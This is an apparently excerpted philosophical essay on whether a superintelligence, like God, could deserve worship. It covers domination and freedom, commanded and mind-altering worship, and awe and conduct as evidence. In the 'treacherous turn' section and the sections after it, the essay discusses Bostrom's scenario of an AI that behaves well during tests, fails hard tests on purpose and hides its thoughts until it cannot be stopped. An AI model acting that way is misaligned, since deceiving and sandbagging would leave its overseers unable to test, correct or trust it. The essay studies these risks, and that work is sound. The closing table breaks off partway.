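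Sparrow thinks we could remain free only if the superintelligence were incapable of acting against our interests, presumably because it could not want to. He doubts that we could build such a machine, or that something with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent. Its fixed idea of our interests might also come to differ from ours.

Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test. Free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. Sparrow thinks people couldn't do this with a superintelligence and would try to please it, as cats and dogs try to please us. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all, though he allows that in some circumstances we might have to accept becoming pets.

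Sparrow is mainly talking about power when he says that we would not be a superintelligence's equals. For Kant, dignity depends on neither power nor intelligence, so people would keep theirs however far a machine surpassed them. But they would lose the security that lets people act on their dignity without courage, like a prisoner who can look a guard in the eye but may be beaten for it.

### God as a dominating power

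"Domination" comes from *dominus*, the Latin for "master" and a word the Latin Bible uses for God. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck observes that Sparrow's argument seems to apply to God too. Luck takes God to be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a God might always act kindly and might even consult us first, but we could never overthrow him or meet him as equals. So if Sparrow is right, we should hope that God does not exist. Anyone who would like God to exist, atheist or not, has to reject part of the argument.

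Luck rejects the assumption that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one version, a friendly superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, it can act against those interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, although the superintelligence dominates humanity in it. He concludes that we should want optimal freedom, which is the most freedom we can have while a well-motivated power can still stop us when it is right to do so.

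Luck's everyday example is parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because children could not have intimacy and good care without it, but that this power should be as limited as possible. Luck admits that this does not justify dominating adults. He says only that a friendly superintelligence would not be bad merely because it reduced our freedom, provided it was the right kind of agent, and he is not confident that it would be the right kind.

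Luck's story is a good argument for restraining humanity, but not for leaving the superintelligence unrestrained. In republican theory, interference is acceptable when the people affected can challenge it, as when police arrest a murderer who can then appeal to a court. The corrupted humans in the story would make bad judges, but their intended victims might make better ones. The case is harder when nobody else is fit to check the dominating power. Luck would accept that power if it were good enough. Sparrow would probably say that accepting it might be wise, but that we would not be free.

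Believers could also reply that God cannot want to do evil, as most theists think, and so may meet the condition that Sparrow doubts any machine could meet. Luck himself says that this inability does not stop God from being an agent. Depending on a master would be much less frightening if his goodwill could never fail. But Pettit requires that we control the power over us, not just that it be reliably good. And a good God might act against some people's interests for the sake of others. Believers who accept Pettit's definition should probably admit that God dominates us but deny that this is bad in his case.

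### Admiring someone and checking their power

Even if Sparrow is right about freedom, a dominating being could still be worthy of reverence, because someone can admire a being's excellence and object to its power over us. The Romans admired Cincinnatus, who became dictator in an emergency and gave up the office as soon as he had won the war, but they still limited dictators to six months. The limit was consistent with their admiration and did not disrespect him, because it protected people from whoever held the office next and from the chance that a good man would change.

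People could likewise revere a benevolent superintelligence for its knowledge and kindness while insisting on being able to switch it off. If they couldn't switch it off, they might have reason to exaggerate their praise, which would then be the flattery that Kant condemned. Their reverence might still be fitting, just as a courtier who flatters a great king may also sincerely admire him.

A being's power over others can, however, count against its character. If it could safely let them check its power but refused because it enjoyed having them at its mercy, it would deserve less admiration, and a misaligned custodian might refuse for worse reasons. This criticism would not apply to God if he cannot give up being almighty, or to a parent who keeps control of a small child. It would apply to a parent who still refused to give up that control when the child was thirty.

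## Whether worship can be commanded or induced

A powerful being that wanted worshippers could order people to worship it or change their minds so that they wanted to. If either method worked, the being could get people to worship it whatever its character. Someone who thinks supreme power is enough to merit worship should find nothing wrong with this, since the being would only be producing a response it already deserved. But if a being must be good to merit worship, we also have to ask whether a good being would use these methods.

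### The command at gunpoint

Brown and Nagasawa (2005), in *I Can't Make You Worship Me*, argue that nobody can worship because they were ordered to. In their example, John points a gun at Kate and commands her to worship him. Kate can praise him, but if she does so just because he ordered it, she is only pretending to worship him. To worship John, she would have to praise him because she believes he deserves it.

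Kate might secretly believe this already, in which case she would really worship John when she sang, but his order would still not be her reason. Brown and Nagasawa therefore distinguish conforming to a command from complying with it. You conform if you do what is commanded, for whatever reason, and you comply only if the command itself is your reason. Someone who keeps the sabbath to impress the neighbours conforms to God's command but does not comply with it.

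They use this distinction to argue that divine command theory is inconsistent with a duty to worship God:

1. If God commands something, we have an obligation to comply, so the command must be our reason for doing it.
2. A command cannot be anyone's reason for genuine worship.
3. So nobody can comply with a command to worship.
4. Nobody can have an obligation to do the impossible.
5. So God does not command worship.
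6. According to divine command theory, we have an obligation to do something only if God commands it.
7. So if divine command theory is true, we have no obligation to worship God.

Some divine command theorists would reject step 1. A blog post, *On Brown & Nagasawa on Divine Command Theory* (2009), cites William Warburton, who thought that God's authority makes acts obligatory but that people can also do them out of reason or cultivated good moral feelings. Brown and Nagasawa defend the step by imagining someone who sets out to defy God, misunderstands his commands, and obeys them all by accident. Without step 1, they say, a divine command theorist could not criticize her morally. But a divine command theorist could say that she has a bad character even though she has broken no duty.

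Step 2 applies to any commander, whether or not divine command theory is true. One objection is that Kate could have two reasons to worship John, his merits and his order. Brown and Nagasawa reply that an order cannot be even one of her reasons to worship him, though it can be a reason to act as if she worshipped him.

This seems right about the attitude of worship but less clearly right about the acts that express it. A boy may feel grateful to his grandmother for a present and write to her on Sunday because his mother told him to. His letter still expresses real thanks. Likewise, a believer who already thinks God worthy of worship may kneel at a certain hour because God commanded it.

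Sheikh (2025) suggests in *To Obey is to Worship* that if people were born with an urge to thank God but did not know how, they might perform a particular ritual partly because God had prescribed it. Sheikh also suggests that obedience may itself be a form of worship, as some accounts hold, most notably in Islam. On that view, someone who does something because God commanded it is already worshipping him. But Kate would then also be worshipping John when she obeys him at gunpoint, unless only reverent obedience counts. If reverence is required, John cannot make Kate worship him by ordering it, because his order cannot make her revere him.

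A powerful being could therefore fill its temples by giving orders and still have no worshippers.

### Whether demanding worship is egotistical

Commanding worship might also be evidence that a being is unworthy of it. Choo asks us to imagine admiring Mother Teresa for her good works and then discovering that she has been commanding people to praise her. Most of us would begin to doubt that she deserved praise. If a being that commands worship must be egotistical, and an egotistical being cannot be worthy of worship, then no being that commands worship is worthy of it. Benjamin Franklin likewise could not imagine that God required our praise, and thought him "even infinitely above it".

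One reply comes from the philosopher Paul Copan, who understands pride as thinking more highly of yourself than you should. On his view, human beings who demand worship always overestimate themselves, but a being worthy of worship would not be overestimating itself by demanding it. Choo thinks this reply is incomplete because pride can take other forms. Some philosophers describe it as caring too much about status, or as flaunting your good qualities, and you can do either without overestimating yourself. For example, a great pianist who constantly orders her guests to applaud may be as good as she thinks she is.

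Choo prefers to ask why the being commands worship. It might be because worship is good for the worshippers. He cites experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Stellar and colleagues in which people who experienced awe gave a more balanced account of their strengths and weaknesses and were more willing to credit outside forces for their achievements. Other research links gratitude to helping strangers.

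These findings support the command only weakly. Awe at a mountain range might make people just as humble, and gratitude to friends might make them just as helpful. A being that cared only about such effects would have no reason to demand that people direct their awe and gratitude toward it.

Choo's other suggestion is that worship improves the relationship between the worshipper and the being she worships, which does explain why the being would want to be worshipped. We take people for granted unless we sometimes stop to think about what is good in them, which is partly why we have birthdays and Mother's Day. Choo also quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who thought that praise completes our enjoyment of something. A football fan who had to watch his team score without making a sound would miss part of the pleasure. Lewis concluded that when God commands us to worship him, he is inviting us to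 enjoy him.

This answers the charge of egotism if the being's motive is the one Choo describes. But a vain being could give the same explanation, so we would have to look at how it behaved. If it were angry when people flourished without worshipping it, we could reasonably doubt that it had commanded worship for their benefit.

It also matters whether the being punishes people who decline to worship it. *Why there is no obligation to love God* (Bell and Renz 2023) describes a case in which Abby wants to marry Olivia, and marrying her would make Olivia truly happy. Olivia still has a right to refuse, and Abby would wrong her terribly by locking her in a basement for it. Bell and Renz think that even God has no right to demand an intimate relationship with autonomous beings. In their view, refusing him may be foolish and show a bad character, but it violates no duty, so he may not punish it.

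They admit that comparing people to small children is a serious objection, since parents do not need a baby's consent to change its nappy. They answer that God made people able to reason and choose how they live, which suggests that he wants them to come to him by choice. Their argument is about love rather than worship, and they treat every duty as enforceable by others, which many philosophers deny. Even so, Choo's defence of a God who commands worship for our good is much harder to extend to a God who tortures those who refuse.

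### Commanding what nobody can do on command

Choo also considers an argument that builds on Brown and Nagasawa's conclusion that nobody can comply with a command to worship. If they are right, a being that issued such a command would either not know that nobody could comply, and so not be very wise, or know it and be giving a pointless order. Neither kind of being seems worthy of worship.

He reports that the philosopher Martijn Blaauw tries to avoid this dilemma by describing a religious man who has never thought of worshipping God. The man reads in the Bible that he is obliged to, thinks and prays about it for a few days, concludes that God is worthy of worship, and begins to worship. Blaauw takes this to show that people can comply with such a command. Brown and Nagasawa could answer that the man only conforms to the command, since it made him consider the matter but his reason for worshipping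 is his conclusion that God is worthy.

Choo's own reply does not depend on who is right about this. He argues that a command can have a point even if nobody can comply with it. Parents tell their children to treat their siblings properly, but hope they will come to do it out of love rather than only because they were told. A being could similarly command worship to lead people to worship it for the right reasons.

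Bayne and Nagasawa objected that we cannot feel awe or love at will. Choo answers that the being might command only people who already have reasons for these feelings, and that we can influence our feelings indirectly. You could not trip accidentally on command, but you could ask a friend to cover the floor with obstacles and then try to cross it. Similarly, a would-be worshipper can spend time thinking about the being's good qualities and what it has done for her.

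John could try this too, by ordering Kate to spend an hour a day reflecting on his good qualities. She might come to admire any he has, but she would also be reflecting on the gun he is holding.

### Love potions and forced worship

A being with enough power could change what Kate thinks of it directly, without a gun. In *'The Little People'*, Aaron Smuts asked whether omnipotence would give its holder the power to make others properly worship it. In *The power to make others worship*, Smuts (2012) answers that it would not, and compares forced worship to love won with a potion. A being could conceivably cause people to worship it, but doing so would violate their autonomy, and the worship would be inauthentic and unfitting. Smuts concludes that no being worthy of worship could use this power, because using it would make the being unworthy.

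This seems to conflict with Brown and Nagasawa, who say that worship, like love, is always voluntary. But "voluntary" can mean either that we choose something or that we do not do it reluctantly. Love is usually voluntary only in the second sense, since people rarely choose to fall in love. Smuts argues in *Love and Free Will* that we do not choose whom we love and would not want to, but that love can still be more or less authentic. Someone who took an imaginary drug, "Lovezac", would not be loving against her will, because the drug would have changed what she wanted.

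Ron (2025), in *Love Potions and Love Letters*, argues that a potion spoils love, even if we never choose whom we love, because it acts on the chemistry of the body and bypasses a person's rational and emotional faculties. Ron contrasts this with a letter whose author knows the recipient so well that it is certain to win her love. Her love is genuine if the letter succeeds by showing her the author's good character, however certain the author was of the result, but it lacks substance if the letter succeeds only because the clever writing excites her for a while.

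Ron uses the comparison to argue that God could cause people to love him without making their love less valuable. If so, a being does not force worship merely by knowing exactly how to win people over. But its power may affect their motives. Ron observes that people who depend heavily on someone may try to please that person for fear of losing what they need, and that anyone who believes in an all-powerful God has some reason to fear upsetting him.

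### A being that alters minds

Suppose a powerful being changes the brains of everyone in a town while they sleep. The day before, some of them thought the being was cruel and most never thought about it. Now they find it magnificent, and they gather in the square to praise it because they sincerely believe it deserves praise. They do not know that anything has happened to them.

A powerful being apparently can produce worship by changing people's minds, although it cannot do so by command. The townspeople feel awe and love, and they sing because they think the being is worthy. They therefore meet Brown and Nagasawa's condition for genuine worship, even though the being caused them to meet it. If it had implanted only an urge to sing, they would be like Kate going through the motions. Smuts also allows that a being could make people worship it.

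Whether the townspeople's worship is fitting depends on what the being is like. If it is cruel, they are mistaken about it, and their worship is not fitting, however sincere. But suppose the being is good, and a rogue surgeon altered the townspeople without the being's knowledge. Their worship would be just as inauthentic, since the surgeon bypassed their judgement, but it would be fitting, because the being would have all the qualities they praise. Similarly, a man whom a hypnotist has made afraid of bears is right to fear one that is charging at him.

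So inauthenticity does not by itself make worship unfitting. Smuts's conclusion is easier to defend when the being itself alters the townspeople's minds, because they are then praising someone who has seriously wronged them.

The being might say that it altered the townspeople for their own good, since they may now be happier, humbler and kinder to strangers. Choo thinks benefits of this sort could justify a command to worship. But the command Choo defends lets people consider whether the being is worthy and conclude that it is not, a chance the townspeople never had. The being could have shown them what it was like. That it altered them instead suggests that it either did not expect them to be impressed or did not care what they thought.

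The case is harder to judge when the person consents. Believers often ask God to change their hearts, and in Deuteronomy Moses tells the Israelites that God will circumcise their hearts so that they will love him. Suppose a woman already thinks God worthy of love but feels nothing when she prays, and she asks him to help. He does not seem to wrong her by doing so. The change would bring her feelings into line with her own judgement, whereas the being replaced the townspeople's judgement with its own. Smuts's claim is therefore most plausible if "making" someone worship means causing them to worship without their consent.

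Someone who thinks supreme power is enough to make a being worthy of worship would not be troubled by its altering the townspeople, since this does not reduce its power. Mark Murphy's position is less clear. His perfect being cannot intend evil even as a means, so it could not alter the townspeople if overriding their judgement is an evil.

People who think worship requires goodness may also disagree about whether altering one person's mind makes a being unworthy of it. If only a morally perfect being deserves worship, a single such act would disqualify it. If a being needs only to be far better than its worshippers, as McCoy allows for the sake of argument, it might still be worthy after doing this once, provided it regretted the act and restored the person's former beliefs. A being that left the townspeople as they were and went on enjoying the singing would have a much weaker claim.

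## Whether awe or good conduct shows that a being deserves worship

The townspeople cannot learn from their awe whether the being that altered their minds deserves it, because they would feel it whatever the being was like. But most people who feel awe have not had their minds altered, and some take the feeling as a sign that they have met something worthy of worship. Others trust their god because of how he has treated them. Either kind of evidence is weaker the more likely we would be to have it if the being did not deserve worship.

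### What produces awe

Psychologists paid little attention to awe until Keltner and Haidt (2003) proposed an account of it in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion*. They think every clear case has two features. The person perceives something as vast, whether in physical size or in another way, as with a famous person or a difficult scientific theory. She also cannot fit the experience into her existing picture of the world, so she needs to revise that picture. Five other features can change how awe feels: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural.

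On this account, virtue can contribute to awe, but someone can feel awe of a thing without finding any goodness in it. Keltner and Haidt's examples of what may inspire threatening awe include a charismatic leader like Hitler, according to the Greater Good Science Center's research review *The Science of Awe* (2018).

The review also describes experiments in which people felt awe when they looked up at a grove of towering eucalyptus trees but not when they looked up at a tall building, so size alone is not enough to produce awe. Other participants felt awe while watching a slow-motion video of coloured water dripping into a bowl of milk, which suggests that awe does not require great size and that feeling it does not show that its object deserves worship.

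### Awe of dangerous things

Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The dark side of the sublime*, tested whether vast and threatening things produce a more negative kind of awe. When they asked people to describe an experience of intense awe, about 21 per cent of the accounts involved a threat. Some people remembered the attacks of September 11th or the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Another described crawling to the edge of a mountain ledge 2,000 feet above a lake.

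Gordon's team also measured the effects of such awe and found that a video of the Earth and stars with ominous music raised people's heart rates. In *Feeling awe can sometimes be awful*, Fradera (2017) reports an experiment with 603 participants in which those who watched an ominous video of tornadoes had lower wellbeing afterwards than those who watched a pleasant awe-inspiring video or a neutral one. Threatening awe also seemed to involve feeling powerless, whereas someone contemplating the size of the cosmos may only feel small.

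Psychologists disagree about how to classify awe at threatening things. Chaudhury, Garg and Jiang (2022), in *The Curious Case of Threat-Awe*, regard awe as a positive emotion of wonder and amazement, and argue that threatening awe is a mixed emotion rather than a negative kind of awe. If they are right, people can feel wonder as well as fear when they watch a tornado, which has done nothing to deserve worship. Blaming the fear on the danger and treating the wonder as a response to something better would therefore not make awe more trustworthy to a believer.

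Religious experiences also make up a small share of the awe people report. In *Strengthened social ties in disasters*, a 2023 study, 184 of 244 accounts of threatening awe concerned nature, including natural disasters, while 36 concerned another person and only 8 a religious experience. Among 242 accounts of positive awe, 18 concerned a religious experience. The religious accounts are too few to support firm conclusions, but most of the awe in both groups had nothing to do with a god.

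### What awe is evidence of

People feel awe of storms and dictators as well as saints, so awe is weak evidence that its object deserves worship. It is better evidence that the object is vast and hard to understand, the qualities that make awe fitting. Even someone who thinks supreme power is enough to merit worship should not rely on awe, because people also feel it toward things with hardly any power.

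Awe also often makes people feel small, as when Abraham calls himself dust and ashes. *Small but still significant* (Edwards, 2025) found in a series of experiments that awe made people feel smaller without making them feel insignificant. Feeling small is therefore different from judging that one matters less than something else. A worshipper who takes the feeling as a sign that she has perceived a being of far higher worth needs a further reason for that conclusion.

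Whether someone feels awe also depends on her own character and beliefs. People who dislike ambiguity report feeling awe less often. In a small study of a simulated space flight, all the participants saw the same view of the Earth, but those who felt no awe were, on average, more religious than those who did.

Keltner and Haidt suggest that awe began as a response to powerful leaders, and that it kept groups stable by inclining people to revere a leader and put his interests before their own. If so, we should expect to be in awe of the powerful whether or not they deserve it. But nobody knows why awe evolved, and the psychologists Alice Chirico and David Yaden think it may first have drawn people to high places with wide views, where they could shelter safely and see enemies coming. Against the leader theory, they point out that awe of a person is usually awe of a stranger, while hunter-gatherers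 lived in small groups whose members all knew each other. The experiments are a better reason to distrust awe than either theory, because they show directly that unworthy things can produce it.

The Greater Good Science Center cites an experiment in which awe made people more sceptical of weak arguments. An awestruck person may still be able to judge whether a being is good, but she has to base that judgment on something other than her awe.

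The best reply for a believer is that religious experience contains more than awe. A woman at prayer may feel that someone good and loving is present. Swinburne argues that we should generally believe things are as they seem unless we have a reason for doubt, because otherwise we could not trust our senses either. This gives her experience some weight, and it would be unfair to dismiss it by pointing out that tornadoes also inspire awe. But her belief is supported by the being's apparent goodness, which a powerful deceiver could fake, so her experience carries less weight if she has reason to suspect one.

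### Deference from fear and deference from respect

How other people treat a being might also seem to be evidence of whether it deserves worship. In 2001, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two sources of high rank, dominance and prestige. Dominant people make others defer to them through force and intimidation, while people with prestige receive deference freely because others admire their skill or knowledge and want to learn from them.

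The psychologist Joey Cheng and colleagues tested this distinction in 2013. They put 191 students into small groups of strangers and asked them to rank supplies by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon. Each student made a ranking alone before the group agreed on one, so the researchers could see whose opinions had moved the group. The students also rated one another's dominance and prestige. Those rated as dominant and those rated as prestigious both had more influence, but the others liked the prestigious students and did not much like the dominant ones.

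Someone who saw only the final rankings could not have told which kind of influence had produced them. Similarly, we can't tell from a full temple whether people have come out of fear. We could learn more by asking whether they would still come if the being could no longer hurt them, but nobody can test this with a being whose power has no limits.

Even deference that people give freely is mainly evidence of skill, and people can admire a surgeon's skill without thinking her kind. Henrich and Gil-White also thought that people look for good teachers partly by noticing whom others already defer to. A reputation can therefore grow well beyond the achievements that started it, and a god's billion worshippers have not all judged it independently.

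### Reasons we cannot see

Conduct looks like better evidence than awe that a being deserves worship. We usually learn whether people are good by watching what they do, and Rachels argued that we have to judge a being's goodness before we can call it God. But a being far wiser than we are may act for reasons we cannot understand.

The best-known version of this difficulty comes from the argument that suffering is evidence against God's existence. William Rowe imagined a deer dying slowly and unseen in a forest fire. Its pain does not seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, explains that philosophers called sceptical theists reject the step from "we see no good reason for this" to "there probably is no good reason". Michael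 Bergmann's version is, roughly, that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know about are typical of all those there are.

This is more modest than Mansel's claim that God's goodness may differ in kind from ours, because the sceptical theist can use the word "good" in its ordinary sense. It is also quite plausible, within limits. If I look into a room and see neither elephants nor fleas, I can conclude only that there are no elephants. Our failure to see God's reasons is likewise evidence against them only to the extent that we should expect to see them, and a mind that knew everything could easily have reasons that would never occur to us.

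Critics say that this scepticism spreads to our decisions about how to act. Suppose you find a child in the woods, tied to a tree and left bleeding. You ought to untie the child and call an ambulance. But if, for all you know, the suffering is necessary for some greater good, helping might prevent that good. The philosopher Scott Sehon concludes that a consistent sceptical theist would be morally paralysed.

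This has a fairly good answer. Unknown reasons could favour helping the child just as easily as leaving it there, so we should act on the reasons we know about. God might also allow the danger because he wants people to come to the rescue.

A second criticism is that we might not be able to trust what God tells us. In a summary of the paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher mentions an argument by the philosophers Erik Wielenberg and Stephen Law that if God may have hidden reasons to allow terrible suffering, he may also have hidden reasons to lie. His plans for us could then be quite different from those in the Bible. Mill argued that we can believe a revelation only if God is truthful in the ordinary sense. Wielenberg and Law's argument implies that even this is not enough, because an ordinarily truthful person will sometimes lie for a good enough reason.

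The sceptical theist could again answer that, since hidden reasons could point either way, we should go by the familiar reasons against lying. But this works less well for predicting what God will do than for deciding what we should do. If God exists, he has often allowed things like a child bleeding to death in the woods, despite the familiar reasons against it, so his hidden reasons must often outweigh the familiar ones. We would need to explain why they never outweigh the reasons against lying when he speaks.

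A better reply is that we need not rule out every way of being deceived before we trust. I can trust my eyes without first working out how likely I am to be dreaming, and a believer may trust God in a similar way, perhaps because of what she experiences in prayer. Her trust may well be reasonable, but she is then no longer basing it on God's conduct. If terrible events do not count against God because we see so little of his plans, it is hard to see how pleasant ones can count much in his favour.

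### The evil-god challenge

Law took this problem further in *The Evil-God Challenge* (2010). He asks us to imagine a god who is all-knowing, all-powerful and as evil as possible. Almost nobody believes in such a god, and the obvious reason is that an evil god would not have given us so much good, such as laughter, sunsets and children who love us.

Someone who believed in an evil god could defend him by reversing the explanations that believers in a good God give for evil. Those believers say that God gives us free will so that we can choose to do right, even though some of us do wrong. The evil god's defender could say that he gives us free will so that we can choose to do wrong, which is worse than being forced into it, even though some of us do right. Believers in a good God also say that he allows pain because it makes courage and compassion possible. The defender could reply that the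 evil god allows love because it makes grief possible, and gives people health and beauty so that they will suffer when these fade. The defender could add that the evil god has reasons for any remaining good that we are too limited to understand.

These excuses sound ridiculous, and Law thinks the ordinary versions, which defend a good God, should sound nearly as bad. Many standard arguments for God do not show that he is good. A designer or first cause of the universe could be cruel. An evil god could use miracles and answered prayers to raise people's hopes, and might enjoy giving different nations conflicting revelations and watching them fight. Law concludes that belief in a good God is not significantly more reasonable than belief in an evil one, which most people reject without hesitation.

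The most promising reply is that an evil god could not exist. Swinburne argues that a being who knew everything would also be perfectly good, because it would know which actions were best and would have no irrational desires to stop it from doing them. If he is right, his argument rules out an evil god but not a good one, however well the evidence fits both. Danaher has some sympathy with this. He thinks that if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them.

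This reply has to show that an all-knowing being would care about what is good as well as know it. Mark Murphy, for instance, thinks that even a perfectly rational being could be indifferent to our welfare. Law adds that we can set the argument aside and ask whether the good in the world would by itself rule out an evil god. Most people will say that it would, and they then have to explain why the suffering in the world does not rule out a good one.

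The challenge does not give anyone a reason to believe in an evil god. A character in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* argues that a world with so much good and bad mixed together most likely comes from a source that cares about neither. Taken at face value, the evidence seems to fit an indifferent creator better than an extremely good or an extremely evil one. A believer can answer that we should not take it at face value, but then she needs other evidence that God is good.

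### The treacherous turn

Danaher compares sceptical theism with an argument about AI in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might be able to take control of the future, and that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. He also argues that more resources, including those people need to live, would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The superintelligence could therefore destroy us without hating us. A common example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

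Critics suggested that the makers of such an AI could keep it in a closed environment, test it in realistic situations, and release it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom answers that an unfriendly AI might understand what the tests were for. It would then have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, and only then pursue its real goals. He calls this the treacherous turn. The AI could also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become.

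Sceptical theists say that apparent evil may not be real evil, because God's reasons are beyond us, and Bostrom argues similarly that an AI's apparent kindness may be part of a plan we can't understand. In both cases, the greater mind is so far beyond ours that we can't draw a conclusion from its conduct that we would readily draw about a neighbour. Danaher acknowledges that the cases differ. God would have unlimited intelligence and power, and a superintelligence would not. God is also supposed to have made everything, so everything we experience is some evidence of what he is like, whereas an AI under test shows us only a little of itself in an artificial setting. Danaher thinks this makes scepticism more reasonable about the AI than about God.

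Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them. One is that Bostrom's reasoning leads to absurdity. If good behaviour never shows that an AI is safe, then IBM's question-answering system Watson may already have been dangerous and hiding it. He compares this to Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which nobody lets affect their plans. The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right but has not worried enough, and we should consider stopping AI research altogether. The benefits of AI would not reassure us, because a being with long-term plans could help us for years and still leave us worse off.

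Danaher later conceded that he had pushed the first point too far, after Kaj Sotala told him that people knew enough about how the AI systems of that time worked to be fairly confident about them. The comparison with the sun is also weaker than it looks, because an unfriendly AI, unlike the sun, would have a reason to behave well while people were watching, as an embezzler has a reason to keep tidy accounts. Suspecting such an AI, like suspecting an embezzler, doesn't require us to doubt everything we have learned from experience.

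### What could still count as evidence

How much we can learn by testing a being depends on whether a bad being would understand the tests. Suppose we start out thinking that a being is as likely to be good as bad. A good being always passes our tests, and a bad being that does not understand them passes one time in ten. After three passes, the odds that the being is good are a thousand to one. But a bad being that understands the tests can pass every time. If all bad beings were like this, the odds would still be even after a million passes. If only half of them were, testing could never raise the probability that the being is good above two thirds.

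So good conduct is some evidence that a being is good, because it rules out beings that are bad and careless. To learn more, we need conduct that a clever bad being would be unwilling to copy, and giving up power may be an example. Cincinnatus's return to his farm was good evidence of his character because a man who wanted to be a tyrant would have kept the dictatorship. A superintelligence that let people limit its power would give similar evidence, provided the limits worked. If it knew it could escape them whenever it liked, it would give up no power by accepting them.

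Knowing how a mind works could also help, as it did in Sotala's reply. We trust a calculator because we know how it produces its answers, not because we think well of its character. But Bostrom expects an intelligent enough AI to realise that people might be inspecting its thoughts, and to disguise them. He thinks there may be a brief period when an AI has first seen the point of deception but hasn't yet learned to hide that realisation. Evidence from that period or earlier would be more reliable, though Danaher doubts that we would know what to look for. Believers have nothing comparable to inspect in God's case.

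It also matters whether the being still needs anything from us. A treacherous turn makes sense only for a being that is not yet strong enough to do as it likes. Once a being has nothing to fear, it has much less reason to pretend, so centuries of kindness from it would be better evidence of goodness than any number of tests done before it became that powerful. An almighty God would have been in this position from the start. Some bad beings would still have a motive to pretend, such as Russell's creator, who wanted to enjoy praise he did not deserve. But most would stop being kind, so people could reasonably come to revere a being that stayed kind. They would have had to take a risk first, because if the being had turned out to be cruel, they would have learned this only when they could no longer do anything about it.

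## What each account implies about a misaligned superintelligence

People could avoid this risk if they could infer a superintelligence's character from its intelligence. Swinburne makes a similar inference about God, arguing that a being who knew everything would be perfectly good. If every sufficiently intelligent mind were also perfectly good, nobody would need to test a superintelligence before revering it.

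### Intelligence without goodness

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that we cannot make this inference. His orthogonality thesis says that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Greater intelligence would make it better at counting, but need not make it want anything else.

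Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This leaves out much of what philosophers call rationality. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense if he were very good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

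The orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but Bostrom thinks it could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if there are objective moral facts that nobody could fully understand without being moved to act on them, an AI might plan brilliantly but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

We also can't assume that an AI's goals will improve as it learns. An AI that wants to count sand will count more of it if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal from change. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an AI that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or one that already wants to become more compassionate.

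The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that a superintelligence is supposed to surpass people in virtually every domain of interest, including ethics, so it would have to reason about ethics far better than we do. But a con artist may understand better than most people what honesty requires and why it matters to his victims, without caring about it. If real expertise in ethics includes caring about it, then every superintelligence would be good by definition. But we would have to find out whether a machine was good before we could call it superintelligent, just as Rachels says we must judge a being's goodness before we can call it God.

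The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It shows that we need evidence besides intelligence to conclude that a superintelligence is good, but it does not show that a superintelligence would probably be bad.

Joe Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024) connects this point with worship. Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" for an outlook he finds mainly in Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. Like ordinary atheists, deep atheists do not believe in a good God, but they also refuse to trust nature, or intelligence on its own. If a perfect God were the source of everything, we could trust that whatever exists is somehow good, even when we could not see how. Without such a God, we have no more reason to expect goodness than to expect a sandcastle when we shake a box of sand.

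Carlsmith describes worship as a receptive attitude, like resting in someone's arms. It makes the worshipper vulnerable, so it goes together with trust. He also imagines that people who believe in objective moral truths might hope a paperclip-maximising AI would study moral philosophy, discover that friendship and beauty matter more than paperclips, and change its behaviour. Most philosophers who believe in such truths are less hopeful. They think an AI might learn what is good and not care, like the demons of Christian tradition, who know about God and rebel anyway.

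Much of this is Yudkowsky's view, and Carlsmith does not accept all of it. Carlsmith points out that careful people can trust parents, institutions or natural processes that have a good record. The comparison with sand also depends on one's ethics, since someone who cares only about avoiding suffering should be content with almost any heap of sand. *Notes on deep atheism* (Nielsen, 2025) explores a more hopeful alternative, "optimistic cosmism" in Nielsen's term. But someone who is hopeful about the universe can still want to know a particular machine's goals.

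### Four superintelligences

A misaligned AI need not be wicked. The table compares four AIs with overwhelming power over people. The benevolent one would normally count as aligned, but it would be misaligned with makers who had wanted a weapon.

| The AI | Power | Goodness | Excellence or holiness | Creation or benefit | Autonomy and dignity objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent to humans | Worthy, if being far stronger than us is enough | Unworthy, if goodness requires concern for people | Unworthy, unless it is perfect in other ways | We owe it nothing | Both apply in full |
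| Keeps humans comfortable for its own ends | Same | Unworthy, because its care is only a means | Unworthy, unless it is perfect and using us this way is no evil | We owe it little or nothing | Both apply, though comfortable people may not notice |
| Has values that differ from ours but are morally right | Same | Meets the condition, which may not be sufficient | Has moral excellence but not perfection | We owe it thanks only if it benefits us for our own sake | Obeying it might never be wrong, but we could not check this; dignity still applies |
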